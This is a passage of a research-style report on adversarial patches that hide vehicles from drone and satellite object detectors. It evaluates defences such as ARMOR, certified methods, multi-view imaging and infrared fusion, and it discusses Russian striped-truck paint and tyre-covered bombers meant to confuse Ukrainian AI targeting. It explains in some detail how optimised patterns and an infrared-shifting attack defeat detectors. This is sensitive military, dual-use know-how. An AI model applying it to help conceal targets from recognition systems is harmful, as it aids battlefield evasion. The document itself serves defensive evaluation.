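The table gives average confidence on drone images of a car park. The transfer patch was made for the original detector, and the defence-aware patch was made for the detector under test.

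| Detector | Clean | Random patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Trained further on local images | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Ordinary training on local images accounts for 0.51 of ARMOR's 0.69 gain over the original detector against the transfer patch, so the special method contributes only 0.18. It contributes more, 0.28, against the defence-aware patch.

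On the street scene from Du and colleagues, ARMOR scored 0.62 against a patch designed with knowledge of the defence, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the other defences tested. One of these, PAD, found only one of two patches in an example image. Other ways of optimising the attack lowered ARMOR's score to as little as 0.48. With printed patches on the same street, average confidence was 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 after local training and 0.75 for ARMOR. The published comparison has no printed control.

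ARMOR did less well with motion blur. Its confidence on clean cars fell to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector with ordinary local training. On cars with printed patches, ARMOR scored 0.59 and the other detector scored 0.23. Judged by average confidence alone, ARMOR would be the better choice in blurred video only if about 45% or more of the cars carried patches. A defender who cares much more about detecting hidden vehicles than ordinary traffic might still prefer ARMOR when fewer cars carry them.

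Hardening a model doesn't require finding the patch, so there is no obvious minimum patch size. But a car only a few pixels long may be recognisable mainly from the road or parking bay around it. ARMOR trains the detector to ignore those surroundings, so its advantage could disappear at satellite resolution.

*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) also trains a detector on attacked images. It reports lower attack success in simulated drone tracking, even when the attacker adapts to the defence.

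### Guarantees that depend on patch size and number

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch can hide an object from them, as long as the attacker stays within stated limits, such as a maximum patch size or a single patch.

ObjectSeeker, one of the two that Zheng and colleagues tested, divides an image along horizontal and vertical lines and runs the detector on the parts. The detector can still find an object if any part shows enough of it and contains no patch pixels. Against a single patch, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32% to 69%, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, raised it to 87%. In tests by Jing and colleagues, where many people carried patches, ObjectSeeker often did no better than no defence.

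This approach should work better against small patches, which leave more of the object visible, but objects in aerial images are small too. At 12.5 cm per pixel, a car spans 36 pixels and a 2 m roof patch spans 16, which leaves about 10 pixels at each end. The detector would have to recognise a car from one of those ends. Thirty evenly spaced lines across a 1,024-pixel tile are about 33 pixels apart, so the only line crossing the car might run through the patch. Adding lines would help, but each one requires more detector runs. The approach also assumes a single patch, which is false in a car park full of patched vehicles.

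DetectorGuard, the other certified method, raises an alert when it detects an attack but does not remove the patch. An alert may be enough for a satellite analyst who can look at the image, but it does not give a drone the position of the hidden vehicle.

### Taking a second look

A defender can often make an attack harder by photographing the same place again from another angle or height. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle with probability $p_1$ in one view and $p_2$ in another. Whether or not the two results are independent, the chance that it hides the vehicle in both cannot exceed the smaller probability:

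$$P(\text{hidden in both}) \le \min(p_1, p_2)$$

In simulated tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the roof decal hid vehicles from SegFormer-B0 in 28.9% of views within 10 degrees of overhead, but in only 0.9% of views between 50 and 60 degrees. If those rates held for the same set of vehicles, at most 0.9% would stay hidden in both views. A pattern trained for slanted views might hide more, and the second view helps only if the model can find an unpatched vehicle from that angle.

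Consecutive video frames are less useful because the angle, light and distance barely change between them. Ten frames from one second of hovering may repeat the same error ten times. If a system accepts a detection from any view, it also accepts every view's false alarms, so an evaluator needs to count those too.

### Adding an infrared camera

A patch that only changes visible colours should not hide a warm engine in infrared. Some detectors combine visible and infrared images, but Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* that these detectors are vulnerable because they usually rely on an object appearing in the same place in both images.

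The attack, published in September 2026, puts a natural-looking patch on the target and uses a learned model to predict how the patch's colours would appear in infrared. Software then erases the target from the infrared image by inpainting and pastes it a short distance away. On DroneVehicle, a set of paired aerial images, the attack lowered the mean average precision of the fusion detector COMO from 88% to 22%.

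Zhu and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time. The basic patch hid 32.3% of targets from COMO, compared with about 3% for a random patch. Adding an infrared version raised the rate to 53.1%, but making the patch look natural lowered it to 44.2%. Moving the infrared target raised the rate to 60.2%, and a better balance between strength and appearance raised it to 64.2%.

The attack by Zhu and colleagues shifts the vehicle in the infrared image, which a printed sheet cannot do. They say the shift represents the mismatch that can arise in moving scenes when the two cameras differ in timing, but the attack chooses the shift for each target. The results without the shift are therefore a better guide to what a patch could do, although they rely on predicted rather than measured infrared colours. These results still suggest that a second sensor is not enough by itself.

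The step-by-step results don't include a test of shifted images without a patch, so part of the final effect may come from misalignment alone. A defender can check this by shifting clean infrared images a few pixels and running the detector again. If detection drops sharply, better camera alignment should come before any patch defence. Running a separate detector on each image and flagging disagreements would also stop one misleading image from corrupting the combined result, but it would produce more alerts.

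### What to test first

The easiest test uses images the defender already has. If the archive shows the same vehicles from several heights and angles, an evaluator can add patches digitally and measure how many vehicles stay hidden in every view. Further training on local images is a sensible next step, since it accounted for most of the improvement against the transfer patch in the car park. Patch removal is worth testing only after that, starting with clean images that include roof racks, cargo and other ordinary objects the software might erase.

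Each test should compare the system with and without the defence, using clean vehicles, a size-matched control and the patch. Let $u$ be the miss rate without the defence and $d$ the miss rate with it. The defence's benefit against the pattern itself is

$$(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{control}}) - (d_{\text{patch}} - d_{\text{control}})$$

Suppose a detector misses 30% of vehicles with the patch and 20% with a plain sheet. After hardening, it misses 15% with the patch and 5% with the sheet. The miss rate with the patch has halved, but the pattern still adds 10 points, so the benefit by this formula is zero. The detector has become better at finding vehicles with covered roofs, which is useful, but it is no better at resisting the optimised pattern.

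The last test should use a new patch made with full knowledge of the defence, since a patch made for the old model may fail simply because the model has changed. A defender also has to repeat these tests after each retraining, which in wartime could happen every time an opponent repaints its equipment.

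## Painted vehicles in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns began to appear on social media. In *Zebra Trucks*, published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) on 4 June, Chapple wrote that the paint could hide the trucks from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expected any vivid pattern to be useful for only a short time.

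The photographs show two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KamAZ, and at least two paint designs. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes one as broadly straight stripes and the other as a swirling, leaf-like pattern. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

The trucks' locations are less clear. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) lists the location of one striped KamAZ as unknown. The pictures appeared while Ukraine was attacking Russian supply routes up to 200 km behind the front. In July, a Ukrainian drone crew near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, also described zebra-striped Russian vehicles in Okunev's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026).

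The explanation for the paint comes from pro-Russian military bloggers. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report, quotes one who wrote that it was meant to confuse the guidance of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. Several Western researchers considered this likely, but no Russian official appears to have confirmed it.

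Reports often compare the trucks with the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading through a periscope. Its record at sea is little guide here because, as United24 Media notes, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, target-recognition software doesn't rely on the visual measurements that naval gunners and submariners made.

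### Where paint could interrupt an attack

The Hornet is a small, cheap aircraft with a foam body that carries a warhead into its target. Accounts differ on how much it does by itself. Okunev, who spent several days with the Pokrovsk crew, writes that the operator confirms a target and places a cursor over it. The software then locks on and steers the drone to impact. The unit's deputy commander for drones told Okunev that the Hornet can also detect targets automatically. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation platform, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* (2026), another France 24 repost, found the precise role of AI very difficult to establish.

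Paint would mainly affect the automated search, in which software decides whether something in the video is a military truck. Newdick presumes the paint is meant for this stage, and points out that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to a person watching the video.

Stripes that fool detection software can still leave a truck slightly easier to find if an operator is watching the same video. Suppose the software misses 10% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, while the operator misses 50% of plain trucks and 10% of striped ones. If their misses are independent, both miss a plain truck 5% of the time and a striped truck 4% of the time. If nobody is watching, the stripes raise the miss rate from 10% to 40%. Euromaidan Press reports that one operator can supervise several Hornets, so the paint could become more useful as each operator watches less of the video.

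Once an operator has marked a truck, the software may no longer need to recognise it. If the Hornet's tracker matches each frame to a stored template, as the trackers in the FlyTrap study do, the stripes become part of the template and might make the truck easier to follow.

Heat also limits what paint can do. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes systems that tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Stripes change the texture and perhaps the apparent shape, but a running engine stays warm. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal sensors. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank,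 added that the result also depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature. The reports don't establish which sensors the Hornet's recognition software uses.

### How long a new pattern stays useful

The experts RFE/RL interviewed expected that if the paint worked at all, it would be because it was unfamiliar to recognition models. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said these models learn from large sets of labelled images, and Russian vehicles usually have the same camouflage and markings. A model may therefore treat those features as part of what a Russian truck looks like. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of images used in training.

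Humphreys expected any one design to work only briefly. The remedy, according to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his own research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, is to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Russian forces could then change the design and start the cycle again.

Which side gains from this cycle depends on how fast each can move. Suppose a pattern works for $r$ days, until the opponent fields a retrained model, and the trucks then need $q$ days to get a new pattern. The paint is effective for a share of the time equal to

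$$\frac{r}{r+q}$$

If repainting takes 14 days and retraining takes 180, the paint fools the model for 93% of the time. If retraining takes 7 days, this falls to 33%. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that every new pattern works at first and that training on one pattern doesn't help the model recognize the next.

Developers may be able to retrain detectors without waiting for thousands of photographs from the front. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly in simulation, where software could put many different designs on a 3D model of a truck. A detector trained this way might learn to rely less on paint in general. But Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to prepare for an unlimited supply of new patterns.

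Newdick also suggests training drones to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield would look like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too hard on one pattern could react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Marijan's point seems stronger on supply roads, which civilians may also use, so a defender who retrains a model on striped trucks should test it on civilian traffic before using it.

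### Tyres on bombers

Russia had already put tyres on its aircraft, which might confuse software. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car or truck tyres spread over its wings and fuselage. Later photographs show tyres on other aircraft, including Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 strike jet. The practice lasted for at least a year. DroneXL (2024) reports satellite images showing up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

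SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained the tyres. One theory is that they give some physical protection against small drones, which had repeatedly attacked Engels-2. Another is that they break up the aircraft's appearance, in visible light or infrared, for a missile that compares its camera image with stored pictures.

A basic form of image matching shows how the second theory could work. The software shifts and scales the brightness values of the camera image $a$ and the stored picture $b$ so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then calculates their correlation over $N$ pixels:

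$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i b_i$$

Identical images score 1. If tyres replace a share $k$ of the pixels with unrelated values that have the same average and spread, the score falls to about $1-k$. Changing 30% of the pixels would lower the score to 0.7, so a seeker with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the aircraft. Real seekers may use different methods, and their thresholds are secret. This kind of matcher has no neural network to retrain, but its operators could add a stored picture of an aircraft with tyres.

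The closest thing to official support for this theory came in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. Moore said at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose.

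Moore's quotation supports less than that, because he described what tyres do to computer vision models without giving test results or saying what Russian commanders intended. The timing doesn't show why the tyres were used either. They appeared after the drone attacks, but also at around the time Ukraine began using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared imaging seeker.

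The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* finds further support in a Russian aviation channel's call for light shelters over aircraft instead of hardened ones. But that call fits both theories, because a light roof could also set off a small drone's charge before it reached the wing. The tyres may have served both purposes.

Moore's main concern was how slowly armed forces update their models. If relabelling images and retraining took six months, an opponent could replace the tyres with something else the next day. Moore wanted the people who first notice such a change to be able to label new images and send them for retraining. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise concludes that target-recognition models need continuous data from the field as opponents change their methods.

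Russian forces have also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2. These serve the opposite purpose from the tyres, since they are meant to make empty ground look like an aircraft.

### Unfamiliar patterns and optimised ones

Nobody has shown that the truck paint or the tyres were optimised against a model. Someone painting a truck by hand can make it look unusual without knowing whether the change will raise or lower a detector's score. An optimiser calculates which changes lower it. For a small change $\delta$ to the pixel values $x$, the new score is approximately

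$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient. The most damaging change of a given size points directly against $g$. A random change of the same size typically moves the score by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, and it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The 2 m roof decal seen from 40 m covers about 1,260 pixels with three colour values each, so a random change would have about a sixtieth of the effect.

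Broad stripes over a whole truck are neither small nor random in this sense, so they could have a much larger effect than the formula implies. The nearest published measurement may be from the *PADetBench* simulation, where an unoptimised random texture hid many vehicles from Faster R-CNN but few from the newer YOLOv8.

Retraining should remove much of the advantage of a pattern that works only because it is new. But an optimised patch exploits features the model has learned, and an attacker with access to the retrained model can compute a new one. In the *ARMOR* car-park tests, a patch made for a detector retrained on ordinary local images still more than halved the detector's confidence. A defender facing optimised patches may therefore need to train the detector against newly computed patches or use another defence described earlier.

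The two kinds of pattern can overlap. According to Brave1, Russian forces are continuously testing new camouflage. If they tried many designs against a captured drone or a similar public model and kept the best, they would be doing crude gradient-free optimisation. A photograph of a painted truck can't show whether its pattern was chosen this way.

### No published detection rate

None of these reports gives a detection rate for striped trucks or for aircraft covered in tyres. They offer opinions instead, mostly from people with a stake in the answer. United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying that the paint will not prevent strikes in any way. One of the Hornet operators told Okunev that the crew "welcome" the painting and pointed to its strike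 statistics. Ukrainian soldiers would have reason to say this whether or not the paint worked. One of the Russian bloggers also thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms, which is slightly stronger evidence.

The crew's statistics don't show whether the stripes work. Its unit ranked first in the Ukrainian forces for targets hit at its range in April 2026, but that was before the striped trucks appeared in photographs, and Okunev withholds the number of strikes for security reasons. Strike videos are also a biased sample because they show the striped trucks that drones hit, while trucks that the software never flagged may leave no record that anyone reviews.

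A useful test would compare how often the software flags striped and ordinary trucks of the same model before an operator steps in, with both viewed from the same drone at similar heights and in similar light. About 200 independent sightings of each kind would give an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% at the 5% significance level. Adding trucks repainted in a plain, unfamiliar colour would show whether any new paint has the same effect as the stripes.
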